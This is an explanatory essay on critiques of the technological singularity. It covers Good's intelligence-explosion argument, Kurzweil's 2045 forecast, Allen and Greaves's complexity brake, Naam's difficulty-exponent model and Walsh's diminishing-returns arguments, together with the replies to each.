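# Critiques of the singularity by technologists and AI researchers

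## The claim of runaway machine intelligence and its critics

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence begins to improve itself so fast that nobody can predict human affairs beyond it. The idea rests on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good called the resulting growth an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the term "singularity".

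Many people who build or study computers doubt that runaway machine intelligence will happen. Between 2008 and 2017, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, the AI researcher Toby Walsh and the magazine editor Kevin Kelly each argued in print that it would not happen, or not soon. They did not all dispute the same parts of the claim, and some accepted much of it.

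### The argument, step by step

The claim under attack has four steps.

1. People build a machine that is better than they are at designing intelligent machines.
2. That machine designs a machine better than itself.
3. The new machine is also a better designer, so it makes the next improvement sooner, or makes a larger one.
4. The cycle repeats and speeds up, and machine intelligence soon leaves human intelligence far behind.

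The classic version of the claim comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). In a widely quoted passage, Good imagines an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

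Good's "unquestionably" is stronger than his premise supports. He assumes that the machine could design a better one, but doesn't specify how much better or how long the work would take. If each improvement is smaller or slower than the last, the cycle can continue forever without an explosion. Naam and Walsh both criticized this gap. Good also assumes more than he needs. His machine beats people at everything, but the cycle requires only a machine that beats them at designing machines, which might be poor at much else.

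Good thought people would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both before they could build an ultraintelligent machine. Allen and Greaves later used much the same premise to argue that the singularity was a long way off, but Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century.

### Vinge's forecast and Kurzweil's date

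The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. In 1958, after John von Neumann's death, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

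Vinge gave his paper at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, and predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed. He named several routes, among them computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Once something smarter than a human was driving progress, he saw no reason it would not create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He thought the transformation might take a month or two, or a day or two. Later writers call a takeoff of days or less a hard takeoff.

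Vinge took his argument for runaway machine intelligence from Good, but based his predicted date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and no machine would ever "wake up".

Kurzweil put much more weight on the trend. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology builds on itself, so its capabilities grow by multiples. The version in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) uses computers as an example. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation. Extending such curves into the future gives a date for the singularity, which Kurzweil puts at around 2045, according to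 Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

The best-known of these curves is Moore's Law, by which the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1975. Forty years at that pace is twenty doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, outlines Allen and Greaves's case in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. The outline starts from the point that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, so more transistors alone are not enough.

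Either Good's argument or Kurzweil's could hold without the other. Transistor counts doubled for decades while human engineers stayed in charge of the designs, so the trend does not require a machine that improves itself. A machine that found better software could also set off Good's cycle on hardware that had stopped improving. Some of the people who took Good most seriously put little weight on Kurzweil's curves. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the consequences of an intelligence explosion, said that it did not know when one would occur, and suspected that AI was mainly a software problem needing new insight, "not a hardware problem that will fall to Moore's Law". Evidence that progress in computing is slowing would therefore weaken the case for Kurzweil's date but have little effect on Good's argument. If self-improvement were shown to stall early, Good's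 argument would suffer, but people might still be able to build superhuman machines by 2045 through their own efforts.

### What would count as a singularity

The word "singularity" has also taken on other meanings. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected several in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, where he rejects recent announcements that the singularity has arrived. He cites an interview in which Kurzweil describes people merging with AI through brain-to-computer interfaces, which is very different from a machine redesigning itself.

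Walsh defines the singularity as the time at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, and at which its intelligence "starts to grow exponentially fast", soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. In the abstract of the 2017 version, Walsh describes the result as runaway technological growth, which is a different outcome. A machine might become vastly more intelligent while technology advanced slowly, if technological progress also depended on experiments, factories and money. Kelly based one of his objections on that possibility.

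Walsh adds two mathematical points, which he calls quibbles. One is that exponential growth never produces a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Compare the function 2^t, which grows exponentially, with 1/(1−t), which grows hyperbolically:

| t | 2^t | 1/(1−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | infinite |

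The exponential and hyperbolic functions both start at 1. The exponential function doubles by t = 1 and stays finite at every later time, while the hyperbolic function grows without bound as t approaches 1.

An exponential quantity doubles at fixed intervals, whereas 1/(1−t) doubles whenever half of the time remaining before t = 1 has passed. It therefore doubles at t = 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, infinitely often before t = 1. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that the world economy has also, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken millennia.

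Vinge's picture, with each generation of machines arriving sooner than the last, resembles the hyperbolic curve more than the exponential one. But acceleration alone does not guarantee a singularity. If a machine's intelligence doubles in one year, then in half a year, then in a quarter, and so on, the intervals add up to two years, and intelligence becomes infinite at that point. If the doublings instead take one year, then a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, each is still quicker than the last, but the total time grows without limit, so intelligence never becomes infinite.

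Naam takes the mathematical meaning seriously and would reserve the word for it. In a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, published as Dvorsky and Naam, in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, he calls a singularity a "divide-by-zero moment" and says that a machine twice as smart as a human could not suddenly make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky's reply is that nobody claims it could. The claim is that machine intelligence would reach a very high value in a short time. Dvorsky has the better of this exchange, because for practical purposes the shape of the curve matters less than its speed. Intelligence that doubled every hour would grow a thousandfold in ten hours, and people would have no time to react, although the growth was only exponential. (Naam has a separate argument against fast takeoffs, which does not depend on the meaning of a word.)

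Walsh's other quibble concerns the scale. If a machine scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years, its growth is exponential, but the base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear growth. Chess ratings are already logarithmic in this way. A lead of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, and 800 points to a hundred to one, so a player whose rating climbs steadily is improving exponentially when measured by odds. Nothing about the player determines which measure is right. Taking the logarithm does not remove the infinity from 1/(1−t), however, because the logarithm also grows without limit as t approaches 1.

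Walsh assumes that there is some measurable property called intelligence, without trying to settle how to measure it. He also assumes that the singularity means exponential growth in this property on an "appropriate and reasonable scale". Kelly would reject even the assumption that such a property exists.

### The critics and what they granted

All five critiques are short pieces for general or mixed audiences. Walsh's is closest to an academic paper, and Pinker's is a brief contribution to a magazine survey. Allen and Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) in direct response to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* addressed Vinge's idea of accelerating generations.

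| Critic | Occupation | Year and outlet | Claim attacked | What the critic grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Cognitive psychologist | 2008, *IEEE Spectrum* | A singularity is coming, and processing power will bring it | Nothing: it will never happen |
| Allen and Greaves | Microsoft co-founder; computer scientist | 2011, *MIT Technology Review* | It will come by about 2045 | It might happen one day |
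| Naam | Technologist and novelist | 2014, Charlie Stross's blog | The first superhuman AI will set off a hard takeoff | Digital minds are possible |
| Walsh | Professor of AI | 2016; *AI Magazine*, 2017 | Self-improving AI will grow exponentially | Superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years |
| Kelly | Founding executive editor of *Wired* | 2017, *Wired* | Superhuman AI will soon arrive and solve our problems | The chance of a singularity is above zero |

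Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years and said that many colleagues agreed. Counted from 2016, that means 2046 to 2056, a range that begins one year after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The two men mostly agree on timing but disagree about what happens next, since Walsh thought that people might have to program much of this intelligence "painfully ourselves".

Allen and Greaves suppose that a singularity "might one day occur" but think that it will be "a very long time coming" because of what they call the complexity brake: the more we understand a natural system, the harder it becomes to understand it further. Their objection is about timing, so it would hold even if Good turned out to be right eventually, as long as the delay was long enough.

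Naam thinks that digital minds are further off than enthusiasts believe, and that the first of them would be unlikely to set off runaway growth in intelligence. Yet he "fully" believes that people can build such minds, and finds nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy to prevent it. He extrapolates from the hardware trend that a supercomputer could simulate a whole human brain in real time by roughly 2035 to 2040. Kelly gave the singularity some chance but thought the usual case for it rested on assumptions without evidence, and only Pinker said flatly that it would never happen.

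### Three questions

The question of whether a critic was right usually needs to be split into three: whether superhuman AI is possible, when it will arrive, and whether progress will accelerate without human help once AI is good enough to do AI research.

Answering one of these three questions seldom settles another. If a machine that beat every human expert at everything appeared tomorrow, it would show that superhuman AI is possible and that Allen and Greaves were wrong about the timing. Walsh's main claim would remain untested until people saw how the machine affected the pace of research. Acceleration could also begin earlier, with machines that are superhuman at programming and little else, and it could be partial. If AI doubled the speed at which human researchers work, progress would accelerate with people involved, but the last question, about what happens without them, would still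 be unanswered.

The critics were judging earlier systems than those of 2026. Naam's examples of leading AI were Google Search and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Walsh's were systems that recognised speech and images. Readers need four terms to follow the newer evidence. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps largely on its own. Today it is usually a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

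Most benchmarks stop at 100%, which raises Walsh's problem of scale again. A curve that flattens near the top may mean that progress has slowed, or only that the test has no harder questions. Training compute helps show whether models are improving because companies buy more chips, which resembles the trend Kurzweil extrapolated, or because AI systems discover better ways to use the same chips, which is closer to what Good had in mind.

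## Allen and Greaves: does building a mind require understanding one?

In October 2011 Allen and Greaves argued that Kurzweil's date of 2045 was much too early. AI Impacts breaks their essay into premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. A singularity needs much better software as well as faster hardware.
2. There are three ways to get that software: work out scientifically how the brain produces thought, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
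3. Scientists won't understand the brain well enough by 2045, because brain science advances irregularly and gets harder as it goes.
4. Nobody will copy a brain by 2045, because a working copy requires knowledge of how the parts behave as well as a scan of where they are.
5. Nobody will build an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because AI research isn't improving exponentially and faces the same growing complexity.

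Allen and Greaves hold that nobody can write the software for a singularity without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition", and that the other two routes run into much the same lack of knowledge. Most of their argument therefore depends on whether people have to understand a mind before they can build one.

The first premise is the least controversial. Allen and Greaves argue that Kurzweil's curves get much of their exponential shape from a constant supply of more powerful computers, and that running today's software faster would not be enough to reach the singularity. A chess program from 2011 would play better chess on a computer a million times faster, but it still couldn't read a newspaper. They also point out that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns generalizes from the past and could stop holding at any time.

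For the third premise, Allen and Greaves turn to the history of neuroscience. Its major discoveries came unpredictably, between long periods of slow laboratory work, and some made researchers re-evaluate what they thought they had settled. Examples include long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons), the arrangement of the cortex in columns, and the brain's ability to rewire itself. Allen and Greaves see no resemblance between this history and the smooth doubling of transistor counts.

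### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves also expect brain science to stay slow because of the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories have to become. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, so someone who understands one transistor and the layout understands a good deal of the machine. They write that evolution and environment have individually refined every circuit in the brain, and that closer study keeps revealing more variation. The economist Arnold Kling quotes this passage in *The Complexity Brake* and suggests that cancer and macroeconomics behave the same way.

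Physics is a harder case for Allen and Greaves. One reader of Kling's post said the world was hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it, and another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody had known about. Both can be right, because a good theory solves some problems and exposes harder ones. But an engineer may need only the solutions.

Allen and Greaves didn't think better brain scans would get around the complexity brake. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with software that simulates a bird in flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. Similarly, a map of every neuron would not show what the neurons do.

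The economist Robin Hanson replied that a detailed enough simulation of a bird's body would fly. A century ago, engineers could work out the principles of flight much more easily than they could simulate a bird, so they built planes. Hanson did not think this showed that people must understand brains in the abstract before they can emulate them. The comparison also causes another difficulty for Allen and Greaves, because the inventors of the aeroplane never needed a full account of how birds fly.

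Allen and Greaves closed by predicting that at the end of the century, far past 2045, people would still be wondering whether the singularity was near. Their evidence can't support a date like that. AI Impacts comments that it is hard to tell from qualitative claims alone whether a field that moves slowly and has far to go will miss a particular deadline. Judging that would require comparable measures of past progress in brain science and AI, which the essay lacks. The irregularity of science also makes a confident forecast harder in both directions, since an unpredictable breakthrough might come early.

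### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine that month. In *Kurzweil responds*, he complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), although the essay's title played on it. The essay cited only an article from 2001. Kurzweil had written the book to answer critics of his earlier work, including those who said that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated.

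He then defended the law of accelerating returns. Nobody can predict the path of one gas particle, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas precisely. Kurzweil thinks technology is similar, with unpredictable projects adding up to a predictable trend. When engineers in the 1950s could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, the pressure to find a replacement grew, and computing moved to a new technology. This argument supports the hardware trend but does not address the first premise, so Allen and Greaves could accept it and still say that the software was missing.

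Kurzweil uses the size of the genome to argue against the complexity brake. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 million bytes. Much of that is repetitive, and he estimates that the design information for the brain takes up only tens of millions of bytes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections. If its design takes up 50 million bytes, there are two million connections for each byte, so the genome can't specify them one by one. Kurzweil concludes that the brain's structure must be highly repetitive, with about a billion pattern-recognizing mechanisms in the cortex and billions of repeated patterns of neurons in the cerebellum.

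This is a good argument against the idea that evolution designed every circuit separately. It is weaker against what Allen and Greaves wrote, because they attributed the variation to both evolution and the environment. Kurzweil grants that experience adds a significant amount of information, though he notes that the same is true of AI systems. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the Al Fin blog, also warned against using the cerebellum as a guide to the complexity of the cerebrum, the much larger part of the brain that includes the cortex.

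A short design can still be hard to understand. Kurzweil had argued over the genome with the biologist PZ Myers a year earlier, but *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) reports that both men agreed nobody can reverse-engineer the brain by examining the genome. The figure of tens of millions of bytes limits how much design there is to discover, but not how long the discovery will take.

On software, Kurzweil cited a production-planning benchmark from a report to the US president and Congress. The benchmark problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003, an improvement of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example shows that software can improve quickly, but the planning problem had an exact mathematical statement throughout, and the programmers only had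 to solve it faster. Allen and Greaves were asking for software that could do things no existing program could do, however fast it ran.

Kurzweil said he had never proposed to simulate a whole brain "bottom up" without understanding how it processes information. He said researchers would have to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the larger modules connect, and then use what they learned to guide AI. He therefore agreed with Allen and Greaves that understanding the brain would help to build AI, and disagreed mainly about how much there was to understand and how long that would take.

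### Copying a brain without understanding it

Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that building a mind does not require understanding one, because people can model systems they do not understand. If thinking depends on the pattern of activity in a brain rather than its material, a sufficiently detailed model of a scanned brain would think, even if nobody knew how. Cannon expected this within the century because the resolution of brain scanning was increasing exponentially. He agreed with Allen and Greaves that a scan would have to capture how the brain changes over time as well as its structure, but he saw no reason why scanners couldn't do both. He mentioned functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) as an example of progress.

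Cannon's objection applies directly to the fourth premise, whose weakest part is the scanner. Naam, who fully believes that uploading is possible, wrote that even a high-end fMRI machine could resolve nothing smaller than about 10,000 neurons, or 10 million synapses (the junctions between neurons). He called the rate of improvement "glacial" and saw no sign that anyone would image single synapses in a living human brain within the next century.

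Destructive methods do much better. Naam describes a machine built by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth that replaces the blood in a piece of brain with plastic, cuts the tissue into slices 30 nanometres thick, and images them with an electron microscope at 5 nanometres per pixel. The images are detailed enough to trace the wiring, but the method only works on the brains of dead people. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, which is about 1.6 × 10²¹ blocks of 5 by 5 by 30 nanometres. At one byte per block, a scan of the whole brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives.

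Even a perfect map of a brain might not be enough to reproduce how it works. Naam cites an IBM simulation roughly the scale of a cat's brain, with 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, which ran about 600 times slower than real time. Its neurons added up their inputs and fired, but they had no receptors for chemicals such as serotonin, so the simulation could not have responded to an antidepressant or alcohol. It also left out glial cells, which outnumber neurons and seem to matter for cognition, and the electric fields through which neurons can affect each other without a synapse. Naam allows that none of this may matter, since engineers simulate bridges without simulating every molecule. But people would find out only by trying, and he expects that early uploads would not behave quite right.

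Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist who makes such maps, describes their limits much as Allen and Greaves do. In FMAI Hub's *Behind the Largest Human Brain Reconstruction to Date*, he says that mapping generates hypotheses but doesn't test them. Researchers have to stimulate or block an area to find out what it does.

Cannon is probably right in principle, then, but the fourth premise has held up well in practice. Even a copied brain might not start an intelligence explosion. Its owners could run it faster and make more copies, which would be a large change in itself. But to design a better mind, someone would have to work out which changes to make, and the complexity brake might apply at that point instead.

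### Building from scratch

Naam doubted that companies would even try to build a mind from scratch. He wrote that nobody was sure how to do it, and that it would take an "epic research project" of unknown length for no obvious return. Buyers want a self-driving car that navigates well, not one with opinions about where to go. Naam also thought a truly sentient machine would raise awkward questions, such as whether switching it off was murder, and that these would slow research tremendously.

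He was writing mainly about sentient AI with a will of its own, although he sometimes called it "strong AI", a term many people use for any AI with general human-level ability. He did expect strong demand for an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions and deal with other people, and he thought it could be "all artifice". That describes the AI agents of 2026 rather well. His argument about incentives fails for capable AI in general, because companies turned out to have strong reasons to build it. The argument also does little to rule out Good's cycle, which doesn't require a machine to feel anything.

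The fifth premise has fared worst. The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models. Engineers choose a network's general structure and a training method, and a computer then adjusts the network's internal numbers until the network predicts its training data well. No one supplies a theory of human cognition, and researchers still understand only part of what happens inside the finished network.

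The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a decade earlier it was far from obvious how much known methods would achieve "merely" with faster computers and bigger datasets. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a character called Shorty claims that size and training time are the key variables, and that a network as big as the brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime, should in principle be enough for human-level AI. A commenter on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* went further and said that AI developers can proceed with a less detailed understanding of their machines than the Wright brothers needed.

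Allen and Greaves argued that AI in 2011 was brittle. The best medical programs contained an immense amount of knowledge about the human body but couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. A reader in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* suspected that strong AI would not be far off once AI could make that inference. Language models now make such inferences easily, and researchers built them without first having to discover how people make them.

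Learned models have also changed what simulation involves. LeCun and Manyika (2026), two AI researchers writing in the journal *Daedalus*, note that engineers sometimes need only the lift and drag on an object, or the turbulence around it. A trained network can predict these at a coarse scale without a detailed simulation of the fluid. For some purposes, a network can learn the result from examples without a programmer working out how all the parts function together, which the bird comparison assumed was necessary.

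Neuroscience may still be getting harder, as Allen and Greaves's complexity brake predicts, but that would make little difference to language models. Their mistake was to assume that AI would have to wait for neuroscience. They could still answer that language models have not produced a singularity, and that the last steps will require real understanding. They may be right, but they would now have to explain why those steps require it when many earlier ones did not.

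Kurzweil's remark about experience looks better in hindsight than his forecasts about brain scanning. The code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the network it produces, and most of the network's complexity comes from the data. This resembles his picture of a compact genome and a brain that learns.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The complexity brake can also be read as a general claim that discoveries become more expensive as a field advances. Economists have tested something very close to this. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

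growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They calculate research productivity for various industries, products and firms by dividing growth by research effort. They measure effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so that a rise in pay doesn't look like a rise in effort. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising and productivity was falling. Keeping up the doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A research workforce of the original size would today need about 36 years for a doubling that the industry managed in two.

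In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy finds the same pattern in other evidence. The philosopher David Thorstad adds two cases in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over sixty percent while growth in crop yields fell by fifteen percent.

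Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion by comparing research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. He considers the reply that AI researchers might not face this problem. He grants that they would find it easier to master a large body of existing knowledge, and that the difficulty of doing so is one reason human research slows down. But easy discoveries run out regardless of who is doing the research, so replacing people with machines would not prevent the shortage.

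Progress can continue even as research productivity falls. Chip density kept growing exponentially for four decades because, as Bloom and colleagues explain, large increases in research effort offset the decline. Allen and Greaves were too quick to conclude that advances will come slowly because each is harder than the last. That follows only if research effort fails to keep up.

AI could change that balance by supplying the research effort itself, and the chip figures suggest how much it would need to supply. Thorstad dates the eighteen-fold fall in productivity to the years from 1971 to 2014, enough time for about 21 doublings of density. If the fall was spread evenly, each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before. Suppose AI research followed the same pattern, with AI systems doing all the work. Doublings of their ability would come faster and faster if each one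 raised the total research effort by more than 14%, and would slow down if each raised it by less. The true figure for AI research could be very different, and limits on chips or experiments could hold progress back either way.

Thorstad accepts that diminishing productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. It is a much bigger obstacle to raising machine intelligence by many orders of magnitude, because even a small decline compounds over many rounds. Allen and Greaves used the complexity brake to argue that superhuman AI would not arrive by 2045, but the economic evidence counts more strongly against the long series of improvements that Good expected to follow.

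## Naam and Walsh: does each improvement make the next one harder?

Good's argument depends on a long series of improvements that keep arriving sooner or getting bigger. In 2014 Naam argued that this is very unlikely, because "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". Building a mind twice as intelligent probably takes more than twice the work, so a smarter designer also faces a harder job. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether the designer's ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next design.

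### Naam's model

Naam measures intelligence by the ability to do AI research. A human team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. The work needed to build a mind rises with its intelligence to the power p, the difficulty exponent, so if p = 2, a mind of 2 takes four times as much work as a mind of 1. Every designer works for the same length of time and gets through work in proportion to its intelligence. An AI of intelligence I can therefore do I times as much work as the human team did, which is enough to build a successor of intelligence

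I′ = 2 × I^(1/p)

If p = 2, the first AI builds a successor with an intelligence of 2.83, about 40% more than its own. That successor builds one with an intelligence of 3.36, a gain of 19%. Later generations approach 4, twice the first AI's intelligence, but never reach it, so Naam concludes that this is "not a takeoff."

The ceiling is the level at which a designer can only just build its own equal, which works out as 2^(p/(p−1)). It depends heavily on p:

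| Difficulty | First four AIs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| p = 1.1 | 2, 3.76, 6.66, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| p = 1.5 | 2, 3.17, 4.32, 5.31 | 8 |
| p = 2 | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| Exponential | 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10 | 3.15 |

In the last row, each extra unit of intelligence multiplies the work by about 2.7. Naam thought it "not at all unlikely" that intelligence is this hard to increase, according to a follow-up post that the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

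In his original post, Naam wrote instead that the first AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. He probably got this figure by dividing √2 by 2, which ignores that a team with an intelligence of 1 had already built an AI with an intelligence of 2. Gwern pointed out that the AI could get a successor 100% as intelligent by copying itself. Naam's corrected version avoids this problem.

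Even a ceiling of 4 is far above any single person, because Naam's unit is the ability of the whole team that built the first AI. At p = 1.1, the 25th AI would be about a thousand times as capable as that team. Naam allowed for values of p this close to 1 by saying that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it.

### Letting the work add up

Gwern's main objection is that Naam gives every generation the same resources. If p = 2 and an AI at the ceiling of 4 worked for twice as long, or on twice as many computers, it could build an AI at level 5.66. Gwern suggests saying that each doubling of intelligence needs more computing than the last, rather than that a fixed amount of computing produces less and less intelligence. An AI that can get more computers then need not stop at any particular level.

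Naam's designers also start from scratch each time, whereas real researchers build on earlier work. Suppose instead that work accumulates, so that reaching intelligence I takes I^p units of work in total, and the AI adds work at a rate proportional to I. Then d(I^p)/dt is proportional to I, which gives

dI/dt ∝ I^(2−p)

This removes the ceiling for every value of p. Intelligence grows linearly if p = 2, exponentially if p = 1, and somewhere between the two if p is between 1 and 2. It goes to infinity in a finite time, like 1/(1−t), only if p is below 1.

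Each doubling takes 2^p times as much work as the one before, but a mind twice as capable does it, so it takes 2^(p−1) times as long. At p = 2 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at p = 0.5 each takes about 29% less time. Doublings keep a steady pace at p = 1, and *Why AI may not foom* gives the same threshold, where each doubling is about twice as difficult as the one before.

Naam's conclusion therefore still holds for p above 1, but without his ceiling. Intelligence would keep growing, but each doubling would take longer. However, nobody knows p for AI research. Naam argued from what he calls an analogy with computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the problem doubles in size.

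### Intel, copies and testing time

Naam's other evidence was Intel, which in 2014 used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then ran better software for designing the next generation. This feedback loop helped drive Moore's Law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant.

Bloom and colleagues' chip figures suggest a different lesson from the one Naam drew. Each doubling of chip density took about 14% more research effort than the last, which corresponds to a p of only about 0.2. If doubling the density had also doubled Intel's research effort, the doublings would have come faster and faster. They didn't, because faster chips sped up only part of the work, and engineers and factories had to do the rest. A feedback loop can therefore exist and still be too weak to cause a takeoff, though Intel's history doesn't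 tell us what would happen if AI did nearly all of the research.

Naam also doubted that the first superhuman AI would matter much, because one AI wouldn't equal the tens or hundreds of thousands of people who had contributed to it, counting everyone who worked on the hardware. The science-fiction writer William Hertling replied that people would run more than one. Very strong human chess players probably number in the hundreds or low thousands, but many millions of computers can run the best chess program. If computing power doubled every 18 months, an AI that at first needed 10,000 computers would need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Hertling called this a soft takeoff and thought it would still make the future unknowable.

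Hertling agreed with Naam that a hard takeoff was unlikely, and added that an AI would need time to test its ideas. If it tries 1,000 of them, and each needs ten hours of training and two hours of checking, one round of improvement takes 1.4 years. Running the tests side by side would shorten this, but he assumed that the first AI would be too large for that.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proves that intelligence can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes a year, even p = 0.5 in Naam's formula gives 2, 8, 128 and 32,768, which is extremely fast growth but finite at every date. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but developing better methods for the main stage of training takes months, and developing new chipmaking equipment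 can take decades. The paper's author considers it very unlikely that these times can keep falling indefinitely, and sketches a plausible path in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into a faster exponential and finally levels off.

Duplicated effort makes an explosion harder still. If twice as many researchers produce only one and a half times as much progress, the threshold for p in the paper's equations falls from 1 to about 0.6. But growth can be dangerous without being explosive. A tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year, even though the shape of the curve would stay the same.

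### Shrinking gains and hard problems

Walsh makes a more general argument about diminishing returns. AI systems often improve quickly at first and then run into great difficulty. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never passes 2.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That is correct, but the series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10, which would take about 237 years at one generation a week. His better reply is that an improved AI might find more valuable improvements, so returns might not diminish. Neither man offers measurements, and Walsh's halving illustrates what could happen.

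Walsh also argues that computational complexity limits any machine. Some algorithms take so much longer on larger problems that even exponential improvement in computers can't make up for it. Some problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve every case. In his debate with Dvorsky, Naam used a similar argument against fast takeoffs. He said that exponentially more computing power yields something like linear progress on NP-hard problems. A standard example of such a problem is finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

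Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence wouldn't have to solve undecidable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Gwern adds that the theorems are usually about exact answers in the worst case, whereas practical work can use approximations. For example, by 2007 people had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. A small advantage can also matter a great deal. Chess gets harder just as steeply for a program as for Magnus Carlsen, but by Gwern's calculation the best program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Carlsen at his peak.

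Walsh concedes that much of AI consists of finding good-enough answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case. He claims only that such answers have limits too. He is surely right, but this leaves open whether the limits are just above human ability or far beyond it.

### Doing a task and improving the learner

Another of Walsh's arguments, which he considers among the strongest, is that people who expect a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at learning. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that if people produced a human-level AI by machine learning, they would probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards. Walsh saw no reason to expect that. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but a system that recognises speech doesn't improve deep learning. People had to improve it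 themselves, and progress was neither quick nor easy. Humans also learn new tasks much more easily than they learn how to learn, and average performance on IQ tests rose only slowly over a century.

Yampolskiy answers that a system better than people at everything would be better at AI research, and would improve its successors if improvement were possible. But he admits that nobody knows whether it is, and says this objection is probably Walsh's strongest.

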